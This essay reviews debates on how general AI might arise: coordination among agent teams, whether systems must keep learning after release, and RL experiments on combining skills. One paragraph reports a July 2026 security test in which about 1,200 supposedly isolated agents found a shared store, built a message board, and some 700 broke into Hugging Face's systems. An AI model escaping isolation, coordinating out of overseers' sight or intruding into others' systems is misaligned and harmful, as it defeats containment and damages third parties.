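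Groups of AI agents would have some advantages over human organisations, because they can exchange information very quickly and one coordinator can deal with every member directly, without layers of managers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large collectives of agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which it defines as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. But the agents in those collectives would already be general, so combining them would only make a general system more powerful.

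### Coordination as an ability of its own

Getting agents to work well together may be hard even if linking them is easy. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) builds an economic model on this difference, separating an agent's competence (how well it does particular kinds of work, such as coding or writing) from its coordination (how well it works with others).

In their worked example, a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. The product needs both skills, so the model defines a team's competence as the harmonic mean of its average scores in the two skills, which gives more weight to the lower score. A coder alone gets 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is 5, although no member has improved.

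Suppose an AI model scores 3 in both skills. It beats every coder and every writer individually, but a mixed team of coders and writers beats it if they coordinate equally well. Adding copies of the model does not raise its competence, because their average is still 3 in both skills. Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage that agents may be copies of one model, since copies are less likely to work against each other. But copies also share the same weaknesses, so they cannot supply the complementary skills that the patchwork hypothesis depends on.

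Coordination determines how large a team can usefully grow. If *L* is the team's competence, *c* its average coordination score and *m* the number of workers, then

output per worker = *L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

The middle term grows as workers divide the labour, then levels off. When *c* is below 1, the last term shrinks as workers spend more attention on one another. Output per worker is highest when *m* = 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1, so the best team size is six if *c* is 0.75. At that value, two mixed teams of six produce 165.3 units, while a single team of twelve produces 158.9. Higher competence raises the output of a team of any size but leaves the best size at six. Better coordination raises the best size, to about 43 if *c* is 0.96. Once *c* exceeds 1, the best size has no limit, because each added worker makes the others more productive.

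These numbers are illustrations, and Imas and colleagues describe the formula as a little "ad hoc". The evidence they collect from other researchers suggests that current agents coordinate badly. In one set of tests, systems of several language-model agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks. In another, adding agents lowered performance by 39 to 70 per cent on plans whose steps must be done in order. Both studies date from 2025, and the models have improved since.

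In a September 2026 interview that Imas and colleagues cite, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that agents trained together easily end up working separately. This could happen if, early in training, an agent that hands over half its task gets poor work back and earns a lower reward than an agent that does everything itself. Training would then reinforce working alone before the agents became good enough at sharing work to benefit from it. Brown estimated that coordination among agents accounts for less than 10 per cent of recent breakthroughs, and that the rest come from the ability of single agents to work for a long time.

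However, during a security test in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a shared store of software and used it to set up a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown, because the agents acted on false beliefs about how the test was graded and did not simply carry out their tasks. Even so, the agents found one another and acted together without a coordinator, which Tomašev and colleagues had thought possible.

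### What would count for and against the view

If generality can come from combining parts, a better coordinating agent or a cheaper way to delegate could sharply raise capability even if every model stays the same. Those who expect generality from a single model would look for such rises mainly when a new model appears. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across a range broad enough to count as general. Tests of one agent at a time would miss these networks.

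Researchers could also test the two views by comparing a team of different models with the best single model, giving the single model all the team's tools and the same computing budget. The budgets should be equal because several agents often do better just by computing more. Imas and colleagues cite work in which adding agents brought roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer. The patchwork hypothesis would gain support if mixed teams outperformed the single model across many kinds of task and continued to do so as better models came out. If their lead shrank with each generation, combining parts would look like a temporary way to compensate for weak models.

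A team could also win for the reason Ngo gave, that its coordinator is a general system. To check, researchers could replace every specialist with a copy of the coordinator's model. If the team did just as well, the specialists had added nothing the coordinator lacked. Researchers could also keep the specialists and use a much weaker model as the coordinator. If the team still performed well, that would be good evidence that limited parts are enough. Experiments with harnesses that split tasks into familiar pieces are also relevant to this question.

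Companies' spending on AI will also provide evidence, but more slowly. In the Overcoming Bias post *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson reads Drexler as making a claim about how "lumpy" tasks are, meaning whether they come in large bundles that one system must handle together. If they don't, we should expect companies to buy from many suppliers and have the products delegate work to one another. If the cost of delegating fell and companies still gave nearly all their work to one or two general models, that would count against Drexler's view.

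## The view that systems which stop learning after training cannot be general

Drexler separated the part of an AI system that learns from the part that does the work, and he considered this an advantage. Others think no system built this way can be general, however many parts it has. In their view, much of what a worker needs to know only comes up on the job, so a system that stops learning when its developer releases it will never learn these things.

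### Learning on the job

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) described spending more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays for his podcast. He rated the models five out of ten at these short, language-only tasks, and still hired people to do them.

A new editor may be no better than a model in the first week but is far more useful after six months of noticing which clips the audience likes, working out why cuts failed and making many small corrections. Patel thinks this ability to learn on the job makes people valuable more than their raw intelligence does. A user who wants a model to improve can do little except rewrite its instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next beginner written notes, which would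 not teach anyone to play however good they became.

Patel grants that models learn within a session. When he writes an essay with one, its early suggestions are bad, but they improve once he has shown it his own version of a paragraph. The model loses what it learned about his taste when the session ends. A written summary can preserve some of it, but he found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid improvements that had taken a lot of work because the summary left out the reasons for them.

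Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even without further progress, such work could be automated within five years, because companies could collect data on each task. They disagree partly about whether a job is just a list of tasks. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. A co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, replying on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, expected drastic change at about the same date, but thought that further training by reinforcement learning could resemble human learning, which Patel had denied.

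One person's experience with the models of 2025 is limited evidence about those of 2026. Patel also described the models' reasoning as "baby general intelligence" and doubted only that they could do a whole job.

By the end of 2025, he had sharpened the argument into a dilemma, which *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) reproduces. AI companies were paying for environments in which models practised using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. The dilemma leaves out the companies' bet that practice with enough programs will teach a model how to learn new ones.

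### Practice that is cheap to repeat

RL needs a way to check results. Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a model must also be able to practise easily in thousands of identical copies of a situation, and he calls a domain that allows this "grindable". Suppose that 5 of 1,000 attempts to repair a program succeed. Because every attempt started from the same point, the training algorithm can compare the 5 successes with the 995 failures and reinforce what made the difference. Court cases also have clear results, but they are not grindable, because a lawyer can't argue the same case a thousand times before the same judge.

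Patel's main example is computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary websites and programs through the screen. In June 2026 he judged that progress on computer use had been much slower than on coding and mathematics, even though it is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item. A thousand agents can't practise on Amazon's checkout page because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build copies of popular websites and programs instead, but this takes a lot of human labour.

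The example does not isolate the cause, since Patel himself mentions that models see much less good training material that combines text with images, and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens of context. He also expects computer use to improve quickly once coding agents can build accurate copies of programs themselves. Copied software would not help with work like an election campaign, where he argues a model must learn a great deal from very few attempts.

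### A world bigger than any agent

Patel's argument is about present models and particular jobs. Rich Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, who have founded a company called Oak Lab, make a more general argument. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. Amii (2023), the Alberta institute that hosted an early talk by Javed, puts it more technically, saying that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy (the rule that picks the best action in every situation).

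In their interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton called the hypothesis obvious, because the world contains many other agents. Javed added that the two largest AI systems in existence could not fully model each other, since each would be as complex as the other. An agent must therefore rely on rough approximations, and it does best with ones that suit the part of the world it is in. It has to revise them when it moves or when that part changes.

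Suppose an agent can store 1,000 facts, the world contains a million, and any one job requires 800. If the agent filled its memory at random before release, it would know, on average, less than one of the facts its job required. If it could replace facts as it worked, it could eventually hold all 800. Developers choose training data far better than at random, so the example exaggerates the advantage of continued learning, but it shows why a larger memory and continued learning can partly substitute for each other.

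*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that the problem may not shrink as models grow, because more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to represent. It contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that training in a rich enough range of simulated worlds would probably lead an agent to the underlying rules of reality. Such an agent could move into the real world without further learning. *The World Is Bigger!* supports Sutton and Javed's view with a formal setting in which an agent is limited because it is part of its environment, whatever its capacity.

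Sutton and Javed's objection to synthetic data follows from the same hypothesis. If a company wanted a drone that steered by echoes, like a bat, someone would first have to know which echoes to simulate. The interviewers replied that several self-driving car companies had trained largely in simulation and succeeded. Javed answered that engineers had to keep correcting those simulations against real roads, and asked why the agent should not do that itself. He does not object to an agent practising in a simulation that it has learned from its own experience and can correct.

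The hypothesis explains why a system must keep updating, but it does not specify how often or where. A company that releases a new model every few months is also updating its approximations, though for all its customers at once. Javed considers this inadequate for someone who wants to teach a model something specific. He also thinks that adding to the context is not enough, because the model then responds to new input only in ways that its weights already allow. He contrasts this with people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and cannot walk. They can learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet, replacing a skill that had worked for decades.

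### A design for a system that directs its own learning

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, argue that today's AI systems depend on people to manage their learning. Engineers choose the data, decide when one kind of training should stop and another begin, and repeat the process when the world changes. Children manage their own learning. A toddler with a new toy may try it at random, watch another child or follow an adult's instructions, and can switch between these at any moment. The three researchers propose a three-part design that would let a machine do the same.

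*System A* learns from observation. It predicts the missing part of an input, then adjusts itself to reduce its error. Language models learn this way in pretraining. Infants seem to do something similar between six and nine months of age, when they become better at telling human faces apart and worse at telling monkey faces apart. System A handles huge amounts of data well, but it can't choose what to observe next and is poor at telling causes from coincidences.

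*System B* learns from action, as a child does when learning to walk. It looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

where *r* is the reward at each step and *γ*, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. If *γ* is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. System B can find solutions that nobody has demonstrated, but it needs a great many attempts and a clearly defined reward.

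Each of these systems can make up for some of the other's weaknesses. System A can predict the results of actions, so System B tries fewer of them blindly. System A's prediction errors can also serve as a reward for exploring. System B can move the agent to where there is something useful to observe.

*System M* controls when each of the other two systems is used. It monitors signals such as prediction error and uncertainty, then connects or disconnects those systems and a memory of past events. It does not handle the raw images or movements itself. During sleep, for example, the brain shuts out most sensation and movement while it replays memories and learns from them. Dupoux and colleagues propose that System M's rules stay fixed throughout the agent's life. An outer optimisation process, analogous to evolution, would set those rules and the starting state of the other two systems.

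An agent with this design might learn unfamiliar accounting software by first watching a bookkeeper and predicting what each click will do. Once its predictions were good enough, System M would switch it to trying entries in a practice copy. If the software changed and its prediction errors rose, System M would switch it back to watching.

Researchers have built parts of this. MuZero, a game-playing program, learns a model of a game and plans with it, and other programs choose which examples to learn from. But engineers still fix the overall training procedure in advance. Dupoux and colleagues call their design only a "blueprint" and report no experiment with the complete system, so their paper is better evidence of what current systems lack than of how to supply it. The paper also does not show that a general system must work this way, since its case for the design rests mainly on how humans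 and animals learn.

### Whether a long context could be enough

The main reply to these arguments, made by supporters of large-scale RL, is that a model does not need to update its weights if its context holds the documents, conversations, mistakes and corrections from an employee's first six months. A model that learned from these well enough would behave like an experienced employee.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares models with fixed weights to aeroplanes, which engineers built with powerful engines and fixed wings, without working out how to flap them. To keep learning after training, a capable model might need only a large context, a good way to retrieve stored material, and the judgement to decide what to keep. That judgement seems to be improving. *When Memories Get Good* reports that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an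 apple, while Claude ignored it, and predicts that this kind of memory will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks that scaling present systems will produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it".

Patel's answer is partly about memory, and his example is Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024. The model stores 320 kilobytes of working data for every token in its context. Its weights take up 0.075 bits per token of training text, about 35 million times less. Six months of full-time work is roughly 1,040 hours, and someone who read or heard 150 words a minute throughout would take in about 12 million tokens. Keeping that many tokens in Llama's context would take about four terabytes, while its weights take up 140 gigabytes.

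These figures do not rule out the long-context reply. Transformer reports that several models already accept one to two million tokens, so a six-month text record is only about six to twelve times too long for them, and newer designs store less per token. A video record would be far longer, at about a billion tokens. Patel himself doubts that model architecture is the real obstacle.

He has two further objections. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told him that models may do worse on contexts longer than those they trained on. Patel takes this as a hint that skill at short tasks does not fully carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. He also thinks people learn by compressing experience into intuitions, and that perfect recall can get in the way of abstraction. A model that had to search six months of transcripts for each decision would learn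 very differently, though that alone would not make it worse at the job.

Learning well in context could also help a model update its weights. Patel describes on-policy self-distillation, in which a model with a week of experience in its context teaches a copy that lacks that experience. The copy attempts a task, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher's. If the teacher gives a 90 per cent probability to checking a vendor's country field and the copy gives 20 per cent, training raises the copy's figure. Nobody has to define a reward, and the copy keeps what it learned without needing the context. If this worked reliably for one user's experience, it would matter much less whether a model first learned something in its context or in its weights.

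### Unable to learn, or unable to learn enough

The claim that present systems cannot learn after release is different from the claim that they cannot learn well enough to matter.

Models can learn in context, and developers can train them further after release, so it is wrong to say that they cannot learn at all. One common method, low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones, which Transformer compares to putting sticky notes in a cookbook. It suits small changes better than large new skills. Cursor's Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, updates its weights from use. But Patel points out that it learns the same thing from everyone, across more than 400 million requests a day. He had seen no model that updated its weights differently for different users.

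Companies also have reasons to keep weights fixed. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, who works on AI architecture at the company, says that customers trust a model because they expect what worked yesterday to work today. A model that kept learning might behave differently for each user, and Transformer notes that malicious users could teach it to be racist. Javed insists that there is a technical obstacle as well as caution, because updating a whole model on a single example causes catastrophic forgetting. Sutton believes that the right algorithm would prevent this forgetting.

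Whether systems learn well enough to matter depends on the job. Someone could test this by giving an agent with notes and a long context the same role as a new employee for six months, without upgrading its model. Patel would be right about that role if the agent stopped improving after two weeks while the employee kept getting better. If they improved at a similar rate, the agent's fixed weights would not be a handicap in that role. This second result might satisfy Patel but not Sutton and Javed, who want an agent to form new concepts from its own experience. Tests such as ARC-AGI-3, which use unfamiliar games, are more relevant to their claim.

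AI could also matter greatly without being general. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger quoted in Transformer, expects that models at roughly their present level would have a "transformational impact" even without continual learning. That contradicts Patel's estimate that few jobs would disappear, but it leaves open whether such models would count as general.

### The prediction for 2026

In August 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, went further and predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer quotes both remarks. gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) traces Douglas's prediction to the No Priors podcast, which released *The 2026 AI Forecast* (2025) that December. Patel was more cautious around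 the same time. According to a comment quoting him on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he expected companies to release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, but thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

As of December 2026, the evidence favours Patel's forecast over Douglas's. In June, Patel still regarded learning from one user's work as an unsolved problem, and Javed described an "algorithmic gap" in an interview this year. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, July 2026) reports that the field largely treats continual learning as a matter of managing context. *RL in Big Worlds* (Levandowski, D'Eramo and colleagues, 2026) announced an August workshop in the hope of "one day" enabling systems to learn while in use. These accounts all date from the summer or earlier, so they cannot rule out a breakthrough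 in the autumn.

Douglas's prediction is also hard to judge, because he did not define "satisfying" in the remark that others quote. A programmer whose agent keeps good notes from week to week might already be satisfied. Patel's standard is an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his channel and its audience as well as a human editor would.

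## Can a model combine skills it has only learned separately?

A system that kept learning on the job would still have to combine each new skill with its old ones, and nobody can train it on every combination in advance. Experiments suggest that language models can combine skills they learned separately, but usually only after practising some combinations. Some kinds of combination are also much harder for them than others. Most of these experiments test a model alone, without a harness that divides up the work.

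### Why long chains fail and larger models do better

Two papers from 2023 gave opposite impressions of whether models can combine skills. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues broke tasks such as long multiplication into graphs of small steps. Models that solved small cases failed on larger ones, and their accuracy collapsed as the graphs grew deeper. Arora and Goyal predicted from theory that larger models would combine more skills at once. They argued that making a model about ten times larger, with proportionally more training text, should double the number of skills it can combine at a given level of performance.

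One argument that models can combine separately learned skills starts from the finding that a tenfold increase in scale roughly halves a model's avoidable errors. Suppose a small model misunderstands 10 per cent of passages that each require two skills, and a model ten times larger misunderstands 5 per cent. Understanding a random pair of these passages requires four skills. The larger model fails only if it misunderstands at least one of the two, which happens at most 5 + 5 = 10 per cent of the time. It is therefore as good with four skills as the small model was with two, even if its training text contained few of those combinations of four skills.

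The argument assumes that text mixes skills more or less at random. Understanding two passages side by side is also easier than using the result of one skill as the input to another. To test the prediction, Arora, Goyal and others built Skill-Mix, a test in which a model must use several randomly chosen skills in a short text on a given topic. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, did reasonably well with five skills.

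Arithmetic shows how both papers could be right. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. At 95 per cent reliability per step, it completes twenty steps 36 per cent of the time; at 99 per cent, it does so 82 per cent of the time. The longest chain it can finish half the time grows from about 13 steps to about 69. A model that has become slightly more reliable at each step can therefore seem to have suddenly learned to solve long problems.

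Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, showed how much the quality of a single skill matters. They trained small models to find routes through one room of a maze. For twelve rounds, they joined each model's own routes into longer ones and trained the model on the results. A model that started with 79.9 per cent accuracy on single rooms ended up averaging 19.4 per cent on mazes of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started with 99.4 per cent averaged 80.9 per cent. Multiplying the starting accuracy once for each room would predict averages of about 25 and 96 per cent, so compounding errors account for most of the gap between the two models but not all of their failures.

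The formula can also mislead, because a model may change its approach when a problem gets longer. Using *OMEGA*, a collection of mathematics problems generated from templates, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined wrong answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to questions about the rank of a matrix. As the problems got harder, calculation fell from about 65 per cent of the model's reasoning to below 40 per cent, and guesses about the answer replaced it. The calculations it still did were more accurate than on easy problems. So the model failed at least partly because it guessed instead of doing some of the calculations, and better arithmetic would not fix that.

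### What reinforcement learning taught that imitation did not

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed an experiment that separates the ability to combine skills from the skills themselves. They wrote 25 small functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names, such as func_16. One function deletes vowels, and another deletes any letter that repeats the one before it. Deleting the vowels from "banana" gives "bnn", and deleting repeats then gives "bn". The opposite order gives "bnn", because "banana" has no adjacent repeats. To answer correctly, a model has to know both functions, apply them in the right order and pass the result of one to the other.

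The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages. In the first, the model saw each function's definition and wrote out worked answers. The researchers then trained it on the correct answers with the definitions removed, so that it had to remember what each function's name meant. In the second stage, the model practised on new problems without definitions. The researchers divided the functions into two groups, had the model practise combining functions from one group, and tested it on combinations from the other. The model had learned every function in the test but had never practised combining them.

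The second stage used either RL, which rewarded correct final answers, or a form of imitation called rejection fine-tuning, in which the model attempts problems and then trains on its own correct answers. The results differed greatly:

| Second stage of training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Imitation on pairs of functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
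| RL on pairs of functions | 64% | 27% |

The model trained by RL on pairs of functions also solved about 15 per cent of problems with four. The model trained on single functions did badly on combinations, and compounding errors cannot explain why. It got about 90 per cent of single functions right, so if its errors were independent, it would have solved about 81 per cent of pairs and 73 per cent of sets of three. Some of the shortfall may have come from unusual intermediate strings, such as very long ones, but most of it seems to be a failure to combine functions.

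One test problem was to alternate the letters of "vptqj" and "nar", then add "xbh" with its vowels removed. The answer is "vnpatrqjxbh", since "xbh" has no vowels. A model trained only by imitation interleaved the first two strings incorrectly and stopped. The model trained by RL on single functions interleaved them correctly but got the relationship between the two functions wrong and left out "xbh". The model trained by RL on pairs worked through both functions and joined the results. On problems with three functions, the other models mostly ignored the combination or got its structure wrong. The model trained on pairs never ignored the combination, and its most common failure was a mistake inside a single function.

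On five-function problems, the RL-trained model's lead over the original model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. This is evidence against some researchers' view that RL only makes a model more likely to choose answers it could already produce. If that were true here, the original model should have caught up when given many attempts. Yuan and colleagues found that the lead shrank on problems with one or two functions, which the original model could already solve given enough attempts. Earlier studies that found no new ability may have tested mostly easier problems like these.

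The ability also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17 per cent of three-number puzzles. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20 per cent, and including pairs of string functions raised it to 35 per cent, although the model had never done RL on Countdown. A model with the same practice on strings but no training in Countdown failed completely. The results give some support to the companies' bet that practice on checkable tasks carries over to others, but the gain was small on harder puzzles, and even the best model solved only about 6 per cent of those with four numbers.

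It is still unclear which part of RL explains its advantage. RL learns from both right and wrong answers, while this form of imitation discards the wrong ones. RL also updates the model much more often. He and colleagues found that RL had a similar advantage over imitating worked solutions written by a program. The model that imitated those solutions did well on problems of familiar length but much worse on longer ones, where an RL-trained model held up better.

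### Mathematical ideas and parts of programs

*OMEGA* trained a model on two mathematical skills separately and then tested it on problems that required both. For example, the model might practise finding the highest common factor of two whole numbers and, separately, factorising polynomials. A test problem then asks for the highest common factor of *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4. These factorise into (*x*² + 1)(*x*³ − 1) and (*x*² + 1)(*x*² − 4), so the answer is *x*² + 1. To find it, the model has to extend the idea of a common factor from whole numbers to polynomials.

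The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each pairing of skills. Afterwards it scored over 69 per cent on many of the separate skills but improved little on the combinations. Yuan and colleagues suggest this happened because the training never rewarded the model for combining skills. Their own model also failed to combine functions after practising only single ones.

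However, practice on separate skills was enough in another experiment, by a team that included several of the same researchers. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a different model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to write programs that simulate bouncing balls and give a ball's position at a stated time. The model practised on 6,000 problems, divided equally among six features, such as gravity, a moving box or several balls. Its accuracy on these stayed near zero for about 200 training steps, then jumped to about 70 per cent. It then also solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems that combined features it had only seen separately, such as a moving box with gravity, up from almost none before training.

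The same model stayed near zero on new kinds of motion, such as a ball whose starting position makes it repeat the same path forever. Mixing familiar features did not help with these problems, which require a new idea about how the ball behaves.

The researchers attribute the contrast with *OMEGA* to how the parts fit together. A programmer can write code for gravity and code for a moving wall separately, then put both into one simulation, but the polynomial problem requires the solver to change how one of the ideas is applied. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also used different models. Qwen3's pretraining data very probably included many programs with several features, and RL may have drawn on what the model learned from them.

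### Practising on whole tasks

If practising skills separately often fails, developers could train models on combined tasks instead. In 2026, He and colleagues compared the two approaches. They used RL to train one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on sequences of operations, using arrays and four other data structures. In a single-operation exercise, a model might insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, to get [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a combined exercise, it would then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, ending with [2, 5, 4, 3].

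A copy of the model trained only on single operations got better at those but improved little on sequences. A copy trained on sequences got better at sequences and was about as good at single operations as the first copy. The gap between them on sequences widened when a sequence mixed insertions with deletions, and was widest on tasks that split into branches and later merged the results. On those branching tasks, the copy trained on single operations still performed each operation almost perfectly, but its success on whole tasks soon fell to near zero as they grew longer. Even the copy trained on whole tasks got much worse as the branching tasks grew.

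He and colleagues give two reasons why skills transfer so poorly in this direction. Errors accumulate over a sequence, and later steps start from situations that single exercises may never cover. For example, a list that has been through ten insertions and deletions may look unlike the tidy lists in the practice problems. But the comparison favours combined training in one way. Both copies trained for the same number of steps, but each combined problem included several operations, so the copy trained on sequences got more practice on each skill. A fairer comparison would give both copies the same number of operations.

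*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of ordinary problems with checkable answers, linked so that the second problem cannot be solved without the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion weights reached 69 per cent accuracy after RL on the pairs, compared with 40 per cent after RL on the original separate problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78 and 58 per cent. A developer can therefore make useful combined exercises from existing problems.

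The shape of a combination also affects what a model learns from combined practice. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tracked this on Countdown by representing each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. RL helped models solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on, and with trees of new shapes. The models first mastered shallow, balanced trees, such as (*a* + *b*) × (*c* − *d*), where each half is about equally hard. They continued to struggle with trees that are deep on the right, such as *a* − (*b* ÷ (*c* + *d*)). This may be because a model writes from left to right, so it must commit to the start of such an expression before working out the rest.

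Practice at combining some skills carries over only partly to combining others. Shin and colleagues taught Qwen3.5-2B 119 text-processing commands, then trained it to join commands into pipelines, in which each command works on the output of the one before. One pipeline takes the first five lines of a file and sorts them in descending order. To make the training answers, the model predicted a command for each step, and a program joined the commands. The researchers kept 30 commands out of the training pipelines, though the model continued to practise them individually. On test pipelines of two to six commands, the model scored 88 per cent when every command had appeared in a training pipeline, 73 per cent when one had not, and 46 per cent when none had.

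### Whether reinforcement learning can start from nothing

All these models had seen some combinations of skills in pretraining, so the experiments don't show whether RL can create the ability to combine skills or only strengthen it. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) concluded in *Select and Improve* that RL could only strengthen this ability in their setting, and they describe their result as "in tension" with that of Yuan and colleagues.

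One experiment used arithmetic problems in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 10 and have scrambled names. With ordinary names, a two-part problem might state that some number times 5 equals 5, and that another number plus the first equals 1. The first number is 1, so the second is 0. The researchers taught one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve one-part problems and gave another copy some two-part problems as well. They then trained both copies with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. Only the copy that had seen two-part problems improved, and it improved substantially.

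A second experiment suggested that RL mostly works with methods a model already has. Some problems were easier to solve forwards, by applying each operation in turn, and others backwards, by undoing the operations from the result. After RL on harder problems, a model that knew only the forward method levelled off at about 60 per cent, and one that knew only the backward method at about 50 per cent. Neither invented the method it had not been shown. A model that had been shown both methods learned which to use for each problem and passed 95 per cent.

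The disagreement with Yuan and colleagues may come from the problems on which each team began RL. Both teams used some form of GRPO, a common RL method that has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, and a success earns 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25. The successes are above that average, so training makes those answers more likely. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds one time in ten gets at least one success in 57 per cent of its groups of eight, compared with less than 1 per cent for a model that succeeds one time in a thousand.

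Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve some two-function problems before RL, and its RL training used problems of that kind. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started RL on problems with three to five parts. If the copy that had never been trained on combinations almost always failed these problems, it had almost no correct answers to learn from, even if RL can teach combination in principle. Krishnamurthy and colleagues don't describe a run in which that copy was first trained with RL on two-part problems.

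Later evidence supports this explanation. Shin and colleagues trained a small network on string problems from the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, using one or two functions, and then trained it with RL on chains of five. It never produced a correct answer, even with twice the compute, so having seen some combinations was not enough. The researchers then briefly trained it to imitate five-function answers built from its own predictions for single functions, of which only 77 per cent were correct. After that, RL improved it steadily. The imitation only had to make correct answers common enough for RL to learn from them.

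Partial credit can have the same effect. In the ball-simulation project, Sun and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on an invented programming puzzle, which it never solved in 128 attempts per problem. It learned nothing from ordinary RL. When they first rewarded its programs for each test passed, and later only for passing every test, the model eventually solved all the problems. The same procedure failed on a harder set of puzzles.

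One result is harder to explain this way. In the workshop presentation *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) report that models learned to combine operations from worked examples, and that RL maintained this ability but did not extend it to longer combinations. The models learned more from a few examples without shortcuts than from ten times as many with them. Reversing a string twice, for example, is a poor exercise in combining functions, because a model can just copy the input. Their models had up to 32 billion weights, so the result is not limited to very small models. The finding about RL conflicts with the progress from two functions to four that Yuan and colleagues measured. A lack of early successes would explain it only if Ma and Anand's models almost always failed the longer combinations they practised on.

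### What best explains the differences

How well models combine skills probably depends most on the type of combination. They do fairly well when each result passes straight to the next skill, or when separate pieces of code can sit in one program. They do worse when a task branches and merges, and worst when one skill changes how another applies, as with the polynomials. Even parts that seem simple to join can affect each other. Shin and colleagues split long additions into blocks and put the answers side by side. This works for 1133 + 2244, because 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77, but fails for 1160 + 2245, because 60 + 45 = 105 and the extra 1 has to carry into the block on the left.

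Pretraining probably explains some of the differences too. Llama's pretraining included a great deal of computer code, which often applies one function to the result of another. Although func_16 was new to Llama, the model had very probably already learned what it means to combine functions this way. A model without that background might need examples of combination before RL could help it. The effect of pretraining is hard to measure because giving functions new names doesn't remove what a model has already learned about combining them.

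A model can also learn to combine skills from examples in its context. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) gave models examples of simple tasks and of a task that combined them. It found that success depended on recognising the combination and matching each skill to the right step. A few examples of the combined task may be enough for a model to do both.

Size is the least certain explanation. Without training on combined problems, the 4-billion-weight model in *Composition-RL* solved 40 per cent of three-problem chains and the 14-billion-weight model solved 70 per cent, as Arora and Goyal would predict, but the 30-billion-weight model solved only 58 per cent. Almost all the training experiments used models with 32 billion weights or fewer, far smaller than the best commercial models. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when Sun and colleagues tested it in 2025, solved about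 80 per cent of the simplest simulations with several balls but only about 10 per cent of those of medium difficulty. Newer models may do much better, but their developers don't publish the training data, so readers can't tell from a correct answer whether the combination was already in that data.

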